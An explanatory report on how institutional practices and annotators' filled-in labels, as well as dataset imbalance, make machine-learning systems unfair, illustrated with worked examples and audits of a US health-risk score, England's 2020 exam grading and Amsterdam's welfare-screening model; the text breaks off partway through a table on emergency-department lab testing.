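# Institutional Bias and Annotator Imputation as Sources of Unfair AI Outputs

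## Dataset imbalance, institutional bias and filled-in data: definitions and classifications

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following a rule that somebody wrote down. The examples are the training data, and the resulting rule is the model. Most commonly, each example pairs information about a case with a label, which is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. A chest X-ray might be labelled "pneumonia", for instance, or a job application "suitable for the post".

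Labels record judgements that people and their organisations made, under some rule or habit, before training began. Many are by-products of routine work, such as a diagnosis that a hospital enters for billing or an arrest that a police officer logs. Others come from annotators, whom developers recruit to label or describe data, for example by marking which online comments are abusive or which faces are smiling.

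A model can serve one group worse than another because of dataset imbalance, or underrepresentation, which means that the data contain too few examples of the group for the model to learn it well. But a model can also treat groups unfairly when it has plenty of examples of each, and two of the reasons lie in how the records were made. One is institutional bias, the tendency of an institution's ordinary rules and practices to favour some groups over others, with or without intent. The other is that people who keep records and label data often fill in by assumption what a form or labelling task asks for but the data do not show. This habit has no standard name, so this report calls it "annotator imputation", after the statistical term for filling in missing values in a dataset.

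### When more data helps

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two engineers. One is building a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds photographs of women until the dataset has as many women as men, and the detector improves. Her colleague is training a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people assigned to candidates. His model predicts that women are suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more records of women, but the model's behavior doesn't change.

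A smile is visible in a photograph, so annotators will mostly label it correctly, and each new picture added correct information that the dataset had lacked. The candidate ratings, however, were the raters' opinions. If the raters marked women down, the new records had the same bias as the old ones. The rating was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of another, in this case the candidate's actual qualification.

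Two years later, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) retold the story with a medical researcher's model in place of the smile detector. The model misses heart attacks in women, and adding records of more women who had heart attacks improves it. The smile detector was the cleaner example because, as the paper later notes, discrimination can lead to higher rates of missed diagnoses in some groups. If the hospital had overlooked heart attacks in women, the extra records would have contained the same missed diagnoses, and the researcher might have been as disappointed as her colleague.

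Imbalance still causes harm on its own. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that developers use to train and compare image classifiers, drew about 45% of its images from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a classifier trained on ImageNet performed significantly worse on some categories, including "bridegroom", when the photographs came from countries such as Pakistan or India. Representative sampling does not always solve the problem. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults a medical model will serve, even a perfectly representative sample gives the model little data on pregnancy.

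Whether a group counts as underrepresented also depends on how people are grouped. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook that Britain's Alan Turing Institute wrote mainly for civil servants, includes a teaching case about a diagnostic aid for skin conditions. The developers used 30,000 diagnosed cases and made sure that the model performed equally well across ethnic groups. In pilots, clinicians reported that it often misdiagnosed patients with dark skin. The ethnic categories had hidden this because skin tone varies considerably among Black patients, and the model did well on lighter tones and worse on darker ones. The developers then added images of darker skin and compared error rates by skin type instead of ethnicity. More data is a sensible remedy in this case, provided that the dermatologists who supplied the labels were as accurate on dark skin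 as on light.

### A worked example

In the second engineer's case, suppose that half of the women in a pool of applicants are qualified, and that the raters mark a fifth of the qualified women as unqualified but make no other mistakes. Of every 100 women, 50 are qualified but 10 of those are labeled unqualified, so the recorded qualification rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

An analyst who draws 100 such records will rarely see exactly 40%. The standard error measures how far a sample's figure typically strays from the figure that an unlimited supply of the same records would give. Here it is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), where n is the number of records, or about 4.9 percentage points for 100 records and 0.5 for 10,000. The gap between the recorded 40% and the true 50% stays at 10 points however many records there are. Combining the two errors in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of their squares,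 gives a typical total error of 11.1 points for 100 records and 10.0 for 10,000.

The larger dataset leaves the analyst worse off in one respect. With 100 records, she would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%, which nearly includes the true value. With 10,000, she would report 39% to 41%, which is further from it.

Suresh and Guttag remark in the first version of their paper that purely random measurement noise is harmless given enough data, because the model converges to what correct measurements would have produced. This is true of ratings that err upwards as often as downwards, but not in general, since random errors in the information about each case weaken the relations that a model can find, however large the dataset. Their main concern is with errors that differ between groups, and the example supports them on that point. This problem is usually called label bias,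 meaning that labels are wrong more often, or in a more harmful direction, for one group than for another.

The pool also includes men, half of whom are qualified, as with the women, and the raters mark all the men correctly. If the applications contain enough information for a model to reproduce the raters' marks exactly, it approves 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women. Two measures of unfairness are common in research on such models.

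The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share who receive the favourable prediction. Here it is 50% minus 40%, or 10 points. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model finds. The model finds all 50 qualified men but only 40 of the 50 qualified women, so the gap is 100% minus 80%, or 20 points. A model satisfies demographic parity or equality of opportunity when the corresponding gap is zero.

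The word "truly" makes that definition hard to apply, because a developer who tests the model seldom knows who is truly qualified and has to rely on the raters' marks. By those marks, the model has found all 50 qualified men and all 40 qualified women, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. The demographic parity gap does not depend on labels and stays at 10 points, but it does not show whether the raters made mistakes. It would be the same if they had made none and only 40 of every 100 women were qualified, say because a training college had turned women away for years. The last two columns of the table compare the two cases.

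| Per 100 people | Men | Women, if raters miss a fifth of the qualified | Women, if fewer are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Raters mark as qualified | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Model approves | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of the qualified whom the model approves | 100% | 80% | 100% |

A developer sees only the two middle rows, where the columns for women are identical, so she cannot work out from these records which case she has. She needs outside evidence, such as a second assessment of the same women or the college's admission books.

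### Two things that institutions do to data

The college and the raters both disadvantaged women, but in different ways. The college affected women's actual qualifications, which were then recorded accurately. The raters made the records inaccurate without changing the qualifications themselves. Institutional bias can work in either way, and much confusion in the literature comes from failing to distinguish the two.

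Policing offers examples of both. Systems that predict where crimes will occur or who will reoffend often use arrests as a proxy for crime. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to arrest more often there, so arrest records exaggerate the difference in crime between neighbourhoods. Better measurement would correct the exaggeration, but Suresh and Guttag add that even a perfect measure of crime might reflect historical factors that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

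They call the real difference historical bias, meaning past inequality that exists in the world and that even perfectly accurate data would carry. The first version of their paper illustrates it with an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and Google had changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Whether that was right depends on what a search engine ought to do, and a more accurate count of chief executives would not settle it. A distorted record is different because it gets a fact wrong, and somebody could in principle check that fact. Anyone whom the law obliges to examine training data for bias therefore has to check whether the data are accurate and also decide what the system ought to do.

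An institution's effect on the world can be hard to spot in accurate data. Leslie and colleagues describe a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The data recorded the deaths correctly, but the hospital had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care as a precaution, which halved their mortality. A doctor who relied on the model would have concluded that asthma protects people, and might have sent these patients home.

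Institutions can distort the record in several ways. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Self-assessment and Risk Management*, an online guide related to the workbook, has an entry for "diagnostic decision bias", in which biased medical training leads clinicians to underdiagnose some groups, so that the dataset reflects their diagnoses rather than the true rate of disease. Uneven scrutiny has a similar effect. Suresh and Guttag describe a group of factories in which one site monitors its workers more closely than the others. That site records more errors, regardless of the quality of the work, and managers may respond by monitoring it even more closely. An institution's decisions can also leave gaps in the data. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for people selected by an earlier decision, such as patients a doctor thought ill enough to test.

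None of this requires ill will. In another of the workbook's teaching cases, a model predicts which patients can safely leave hospital, partly from how near they live to clinics and pharmacies. Local services in several poor areas lacked the resources to keep that information up to date, and some of the clinics had closed, so the model predicts safe discharges for people who will struggle to get care. This is similar to indirect discrimination in British equality law, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Leslie and colleagues give the example of a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, however fluent other candidates may be.

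### What people fill in

Annotators and clerks often have to record information that the material in front of them doesn't show. An annotator may have to name the emotion on a face with a neutral expression, and a clerk may have to fill in a person's ethnicity with only a surname to go by. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mentioned people filling in missing information in this way when it announced its guidance on bias in 2022. It gave an example with higher stakes, in which a person's neighbourhood may influence how likely the authorities are to consider that person a crime suspect.

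This is different from missing-value imputation, in which a developer fills blank fields using a rule or a statistical model. Suresh and Guttag describe that as a routine step in preparing data for a loan-approval model, where developers might interpolate missing parts of an applicant's credit history. The rule may work badly, and worse for some groups than for others. But the developer knows which fields were blank, and can keep a list of them and try another rule. The clerk's guess about ethnicity usually looks like any other entry in the dataset.

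Annotators also make mistakes because they are tired or unfocused, and the workbook's account of annotation bias begins with these causes. Such mistakes tend to be random, but assumptions tend to skew labels in one direction because people who share a stereotype will fill the same gap with the same answer. Leslie and colleagues note that annotators may label facial expressions differently depending on the ethnicity, age or gender of the face, and that they disagree about what counts as harmful content. If most annotators on a project make the same assumption, a majority vote will confirm it.

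The reverse habit, leaving out what is plainly there, has a clear mathematical description. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) studied what people mention when they describe photographs in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*. People mention that a motor scooter is yellow but not that a banana is, since bananas are usually yellow. To measure the omissions, the researchers took photographs that had both free captions and separate labels for the objects in view, and compared the two for 73 kinds of object. The caption writers mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared.

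A model trained on such captions learns to predict what people mention. To recover what is in the picture, Misra and colleagues split the prediction in two:

h(y | I) = r(y | z = 0, I) · v(z = 0 | I) + r(y | z = 1, I) · v(z = 1 | I)

Here I is the image, z records whether the concept is present (1) or absent (0), and y records whether the annotator mentioned it. The probability that the concept is present is v, and the probability of a mention given its presence or absence is r. Suppose a photograph has a 95% chance of showing something yellow (v = 0.95), and annotators mention yellow one time in ten when it is present and never when it is absent. Then h, the probability of a mention, is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A developer who read h as the chance that the picture contains yellow would underestimate that chance by a factor of ten.

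By learning r and v together, the researchers raised mean average precision, a standard score for such classifiers, to 36.3 out of 100 for predicting caption words, compared with 34.0 for the best earlier method. On user-written tags from the photo site Flickr, they doubled the performance of their baseline. These labels were objects and colours, not judgements about people, but the split between z and y applies to any label. Annotator imputation is the case in which y = 1 although the annotator had no way of seeing z.

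### How the classifications sort these problems

Suresh and Guttag sorted the sources of harm by the stage at which each enters. Their first version lists historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. The 2021 version adds learning bias, which arises when a choice in training, such as compressing a model to save space, widens differences in performance. They call the word "bias" heavily overloaded but keep it, mainly because of precedent. Some researchers who study data workers reject the bias framing altogether.

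Suresh and Guttag call dataset imbalance representation bias, and wrong or uneven labels measurement bias. To see the difference, let X and Y be the true characteristics and outcomes of everyone in the population. A sampling function s picks the people who enter the dataset, and two further functions, r and t, turn their true characteristics and outcomes into recorded ones (this r is unrelated to the r in the caption formula). The hiring engineer's mistake was to collect more data, which changes s but still passes every new record through the same r and t. Changing r and t means measuring differently. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a project on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, whose researchers hired annotators from the community who could recognise that some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper.

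The two versions treat historical bias differently. The 2019 version places it in r and t, together with measurement bias, and says that changes to sampling would probably help with neither. The 2021 version places it in X and Y themselves, which fits the paper's own definition better, and says that deliberately over- or undersampling parts of the population might counteract it. The claim that "more data does not help" therefore applies to more of the same data, but not necessarily to a deliberately skewed sample.

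Their scheme also includes aggregation bias, a source of unfairness besides institutions and annotators that balancing a dataset may not remove. It arises when one model serves groups for whom the same measurement means different things. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single model may suit no group well, even if all are equally represented and every label is correct.

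This scheme has no separate category for institutions. A college that turned women away is a source of historical bias. A hospital that tests only the patients it thinks are seriously ill produces representation bias, and one that misdiagnoses patients produces measurement bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum described "preexisting bias" in computer systems in 1996. Suresh and Guttag suggest that this might map onto historical bias when it refers to social stereotypes reflected in datasets, which would exclude errors in a clinic's records.

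In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, the guidance that NIST announced in 2022, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) divide bias into statistical, human and systemic categories, the last of which covers institutions. They complained that efforts to fix biased systems concentrated on computational matters, such as how representative a dataset is, and overlooked institutions and people. They presented their voluntary guidance as a first step, to be followed by formal guidance on assessing and managing bias and a series of public workshops.

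The workbook by Leslie and colleagues sorts biases into five groups. Four are defined by where the bias enters: the world, the data, the design of the system, or the wider "ecosystem" of funding, law and markets. The fifth covers cognitive biases, which occur across the other four.

| Classification | Institutional practices | Filling-in by people | Blank fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Guttag | Historical, representation or measurement bias, according to the effect | Measurement bias | A step in preparing data, with no bias of its own |
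| Schwartz and colleagues | Systemic bias | Human bias | Statistical bias |
| Leslie and colleagues | "World", as an entry separate from historical bias | "Design", as annotation bias | "Data", as missing data bias |

The British and American definitions of institutional bias are nearly identical because both come from a dictionary of media and communication. The Alan Turing Institute's workbook is clearer about what the term covers, since it has separate entries for institutional bias, historical bias and structural racism. It is less clear about the boundary between its "world" and "data" categories. It classifies diagnostic decision bias under "data", although this bias comes from medical schools and clinics, which are institutions. Its entry on missing data covers why values are missing, for instance because teenagers fear punishment if they answer questions about drug use, but not what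 someone later fills in.

NIST's document also uses its terms inconsistently. Schwartz and colleagues write that systemic bias "is also referred to as institutional or historical bias", yet their own diagram lists historical, societal and institutional bias as three kinds of systemic bias. Their glossary also defines each separately, with a Western view of the wider world as the example of historical bias. The terms do differ in meaning. A firm founded last year can have a hiring rule that disadvantages women without any history behind it, and the effects of a discriminatory college can last for decades after the college closes. Treating the terms as synonyms also obscures the distinction between a true record of an unequal world and a false record.

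Some of the public comments that NIST published on the 2021 draft had raised this point. Kathy Rondon, who works in data governance, objected to a definition of bias as deviation from the truth, which the draft had attributed to the International Organization for Standardization. She argued that if the truth is itself discriminatory, accurate data will perpetuate it. Michael Magrath of the security company OneSpan could not find the definition's wording in the standard that the draft cited. The final version keeps the definition, with the caveat that a statistical perspective does not cover the full range of risks. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, argued that societal bias is the product of identifiable social hierarchies and objected to the draft's treatment of it as a by-product of human cognition. The final glossary entry omits that phrase.

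Schwartz and colleagues classify imputation in two ways. They list "data cleaning and imputation factors" among the causes of statistical bias, but treat a person's filling-in of missing or unknown information as human bias. This division can be defended because a formula and a guess call for different checks, though a person chose the formula. Their treatment of the ecological fallacy, an inference about an individual from membership of a group, is harder to defend. They class it as statistical, but an officer who suspects someone because of a neighbourhood is making that inference, and the agency's own announcement gives the neighbourhood case as an example of human bias. It is also odd that they place measurement bias under selection and sampling, since they took the definition from Suresh and Guttag, who took care to separate measurement from sampling.

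The glossary's strangest entry is "annotator reporting bias", which Schwartz and colleagues define as users relying on automation instead of seeking and processing information themselves. They give the same definition for "human reporting bias" and cite Misra and colleagues for both, but that paper is about people leaving out obvious details, such as that bananas are yellow. The glossary already covers over-reliance on automation under "automation complacency", but it has no entry for an annotator who records something the data do not show.

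## Audits of systems in use

An audit examines a system that an organisation already uses, or is trying out, to make decisions about people. An auditor with good access can see the information that went into each decision, the system's score and some of what happened afterwards. She usually can't see what the score is meant to measure, such as how badly a patient needs help or whether a benefit claim is honest. She has to use a stand-in, and the weaker it is, the less she can conclude about the source of an unfair result.

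### A health-risk score that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software that ranks patients by risk. By industry estimates, such software was scoring about 200 million people a year in 2019.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used products. Most software of this kind is proprietary, so outside researchers can often measure a disparity without learning its cause. This team had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' medical records, all from one large academic hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. Patients reported their own race to the hospital. The researchers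 counted anyone who had identified as Black as Black, excluded those who had named another minority group, and counted everyone else as White. If some patients had left the question blank, counting them as White was a small form of imputation.

The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Benefit is hard to predict, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The manufacturer chose total medical costs as the label for need. Each year the software predicted each patient's costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

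Cost was a reasonable choice in some ways. Insurers record it carefully, sicker people generally cost more, and saving money was one purpose of the programme. The Society of Actuaries had also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

To test the scores, Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with equal scores had equal outcomes whatever their race. In symbols, a score R is free of this kind of bias for an outcome Y if

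E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

where E means the average. With cost as the outcome, the software nearly passed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With health as the outcome, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. The difference in blood sugar control at equal scores was large enough to imply a 30% difference in death rates, going by earlier studies of diabetes.

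Both results can hold because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but they couldn't determine from their data how much each contributed. The bills were an accurate record of unequal care, and became misleading only when the manufacturer used them to measure illness.

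The researchers also simulated how the gap affected places on the programme. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, stopping when the next two candidates were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are the study's best-known figures, but 46.5% is probably higher than a fairer algorithm would produce. The simulation never moved White patients up from below the cutoff, even if they were sicker than some of those above it. It also used conditions already in the records, which a working algorithm would have to predict.

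Retraining gives a more realistic number. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
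| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from predicting total costs to predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The group then accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's spending, which matters only if the aim is to find expensive patients.

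The doctors' own judgement corrected little of the difference. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. In a trial version that used a label combining predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. An article by Chicago Booth, where one of the researchers works, gives 86%, but the paper's counts come to 84%. By the time of publication, the researchers had begun working unpaid with the manufacturer to put better measures of health into a later release, so the scores from 2013 to 2015 don't show how the product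 performs today.

Sample imbalance probably isn't the explanation, although Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample. A model with too few Black examples should have predicted their costs badly, and this one predicted them well. The retraining is stronger evidence, because the three new models were trained on the same patients in the same proportions.

A count of chronic conditions would tend to miss more illness among Black patients, because a diagnosis requires seeing a doctor and they had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year, compared with 4.94 for White patients). The true gap in health may therefore be larger than the measured one. A more difficult objection is that predicting costs isn't a mistake if a hospital runs the programme purely to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing emergencies.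 A hospital trying to save money might well prefer to predict avoidable costs, and the model that did so put about 50% more Black patients in its top group than the model of total costs.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. The exams regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to determine more than 700,000 A-level grades, which universities use to select students. It described its method in an interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The method used a statistical formula rather than the kind of machine learning found in the health software, but the problem was similar because the formula had to supply results that nobody had observed.

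Teachers first gave each student the grade they thought most likely, and ranked the students in each subject. The grades were generous, and using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day, although they knew that some would have a bad one. The teachers were filling in missing results, but they were better informed than most people who do this because they had mock exams and coursework.

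Ofqual's model then predicted how many of each grade a school would get in each subject, based on the school's results in earlier years and any change in its students' previous attainment. The exam boards gave out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In a large class, the grade a teacher had proposed therefore had no effect, and the best student could get no more than the highest grade predicted for the school in that subject. Schools also got no credit for improving, because year-to-year trends were too unstable to support a prediction, as Ofqual (2020) explained in a leaflet for schools. The model thus filled the gap in a student's record partly with the results of older students at the same school.

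A handful of past results can't support a prediction either, so small classes followed a different rule. Ofqual measured the size of a class, n, as the harmonic mean of this year's entries and the entries in the earlier years:

n = 1 / (0.5 / n_current + 0.5 / n_past)

This kind of average stays low if either number is low. Students received the grades their teachers had proposed when n was below 5, and the model's grades when n was above 15. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − n) / 10. For example, a school with 8 students this year and 24 in the earlier years has an n of 12, so the teachers' grades have a weight of 0.3. If the teachers proposed an A or better for 50% of the class and the model predicted 20%, the school's share would be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%.

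Because teachers were generous, students in small classes tended to do well. About 72% of schools teaching A-level Latin had classes in the smallest category, compared with 9% of those teaching mathematics. The share of students who got an A or better exceeded Ofqual's statistical prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and 0.4 points in mathematics. Across all A-level subjects, the process lowered 39% of the grades teachers submitted and raised about 2%.

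The share of grades at A or better rose more at independent schools, which charge fees, than at state schools. It rose 4.7 points at independent schools, from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6%, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. If independent schools teach more small classes and more Latin, the small-class rule would explain some of the difference, but Ofqual's figures by type of school don't separate out class size. Part of the rise also reversed a 1.9-point fall the year before. At grade C or better, comprehensives gained slightly more than independent schools (2.5 points compared with 2.3).

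Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. It compared the relationship between grades and characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and eligibility for free school meals in 2020 with the same relationship in 2018 and 2019. This is a sensible way to detect new unfairness, but its baseline includes any disadvantage already present in the earlier results. Ofqual also tested the method on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, though a student can lose a university place over one grade. The test left out schools with fewer than 10 entries in a subject.

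Teachers' grades replaced the calculated grades after a decision on 17 August 2020, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students kept the calculated grade where it was higher.

Ofqual had the most data on large classes, so a shortage of data can't explain why a strong student in a large class at a historically weak school might lose a grade. Students usually gained where data were scarce. It is much less clear how many of the lowered grades were wrong. Teachers had been too generous on average, so many of the reductions were presumably right. Ofqual wrote that some students would think they could have done better, and added, "We will never know." Nobody sat the exams that could have settled individual cases.

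### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam's trial of a model for screening welfare applications, the city tested its own caseworkers for bias as well as the software, which allows a comparison that the other two cases lack. A caseworker there decides whether an application looks doubtful enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

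Three news organisations investigated the project, and their joint article appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests behind it. Privacy law stopped the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent code to officials, who ran it and returned the totals. The journalists had to place some trust in the officials, and the city couldn't reproduce all of its own earlier figures exactly, but the differences didn't change the findings.

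The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, officials removed potentially discriminatory variables after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of citizens and interest groups. The council had complained about the use of year of birth in particular. It also wanted the project stopped, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

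The city trained the system on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this judgment was open to interpretation. The labels were also selective, because they existed only for people whom somebody had chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

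The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The table gives figures from Lighthouse Reports for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first model.

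| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. Conflicts like this are unavoidable in practice when the rate of problem cases differs between groups, and the recorded rates did differ here. Dividing the second row by the third shows that city staff judged the applications of 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating. The totals do not show whether the applications themselves differed or staff judged the two groups differently.

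The caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the opposite of the model's pattern after training on the city's past investigations. So the model had not simply copied their habits. Selective labels may explain the difference. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to the investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing. A model trained on the outcomes would then have learned to rate applicants who resembled the Dutch ones as lower risk, and the caseworkers' bias against Dutch applicants would have led to a model biased against non-Dutch applicants.

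To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among the remaining cases. When the city tested the new model on the earlier applications, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of each group's flags that were wrong grew. The disadvantage of full-time parents, which the city had not checked, also grew.

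In 2023 Amsterdam ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out the right applications. According to openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

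The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, which would have left the city with no human decisions from the same months for comparison. That makes it hard to judge the claim that the model beat the old method.

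Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the Smart Check project in November 2023, and Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias nobody had corrected. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes a pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

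The high share of problem cases in the training data probably explains why the model flagged too many people, and a higher threshold could have dealt with that. It doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Underrepresentation of a group can't explain that by itself either, because the reweighted model's training data was the same in both tests. Reweighting that went too far doesn't easily explain it, because the gap between men and women also reversed. The city had reweighted only for nationality, and in the earlier test this had left the disadvantage of men unchanged.

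Chance could plausibly explain the gap instead. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher would mean about 98 women. The standard error of the difference is about 12.6 people, so a gap of 18 is 1.4 standard errors. Gaps at least that large occur about 15% of the time when two groups have the same underlying rate. The mix of applicants may also have changed since 2022, or the investigators may have judged them differently. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing, which might have shown which explanation was right.

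## Comparing official records with what they are meant to record

Amsterdam could not check whether its investigators had judged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants by the same standard, because the investigators' verdicts were the only evidence of which applications were sound. Most official records have this problem. Researchers can still learn about the bias in a record by comparing it with a second source, by comparing how an institution treated people who were similar when they first came to it, or by studying decisions that were assigned to officials almost at random.

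### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Official records are often incomplete because an official's decision determines which outcomes are recorded. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked people for weapons in about half of the stops and found one in 1.7% of those frisks. Nobody knows how many of the people who weren't frisked were armed, so the results are selective labels, available only for those whom officers chose to frisk.

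Suppose a developer wants to predict who is carrying a weapon. She could train a model only on the people whom officers frisked. If officers frisk one group on weaker grounds, the model may then rate that group as safer than it is, as may have happened in Amsterdam. A theorem about biased searches gives the conditions under which this happens. If she instead counts everyone without a recorded weapon as unarmed, the group that officers frisk more will seem to carry more weapons, even if it doesn't. The same police habit can therefore bias a model in either direction, depending on how the developer treats people who weren't frisked.

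### Matched patients in two emergency departments

Laboratory results are selective labels too, since doctors order tests for the patients they think need them. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Black and White patients got seven common tests in the emergency departments of two American teaching hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (2011 to 2019) and Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor (2015 to 2022). The Boston records come from MIMIC-IV, a public database that many developers use to train medical models.

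In the raw records, which cover about 878,000 visits, White patients were more likely to get six of the seven tests. In Boston, for example, 69.6% of White patients' visits included a complete blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the White patients' median age was also nine years higher, and nurses had rated their cases as somewhat more urgent on arrival. The researchers therefore paired Black patients' visits with White patients' visits, matching them on age, sex, complaint and triage score (the nurse's rating of urgency from 1 to 5). They discarded unmatched visits, which left 94,320 in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

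The table shows the testing rate for matched White patients minus the rate for matched Black patients, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Boston | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel (kidney function and blood chemistry) | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture (bacteria in the blood) | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
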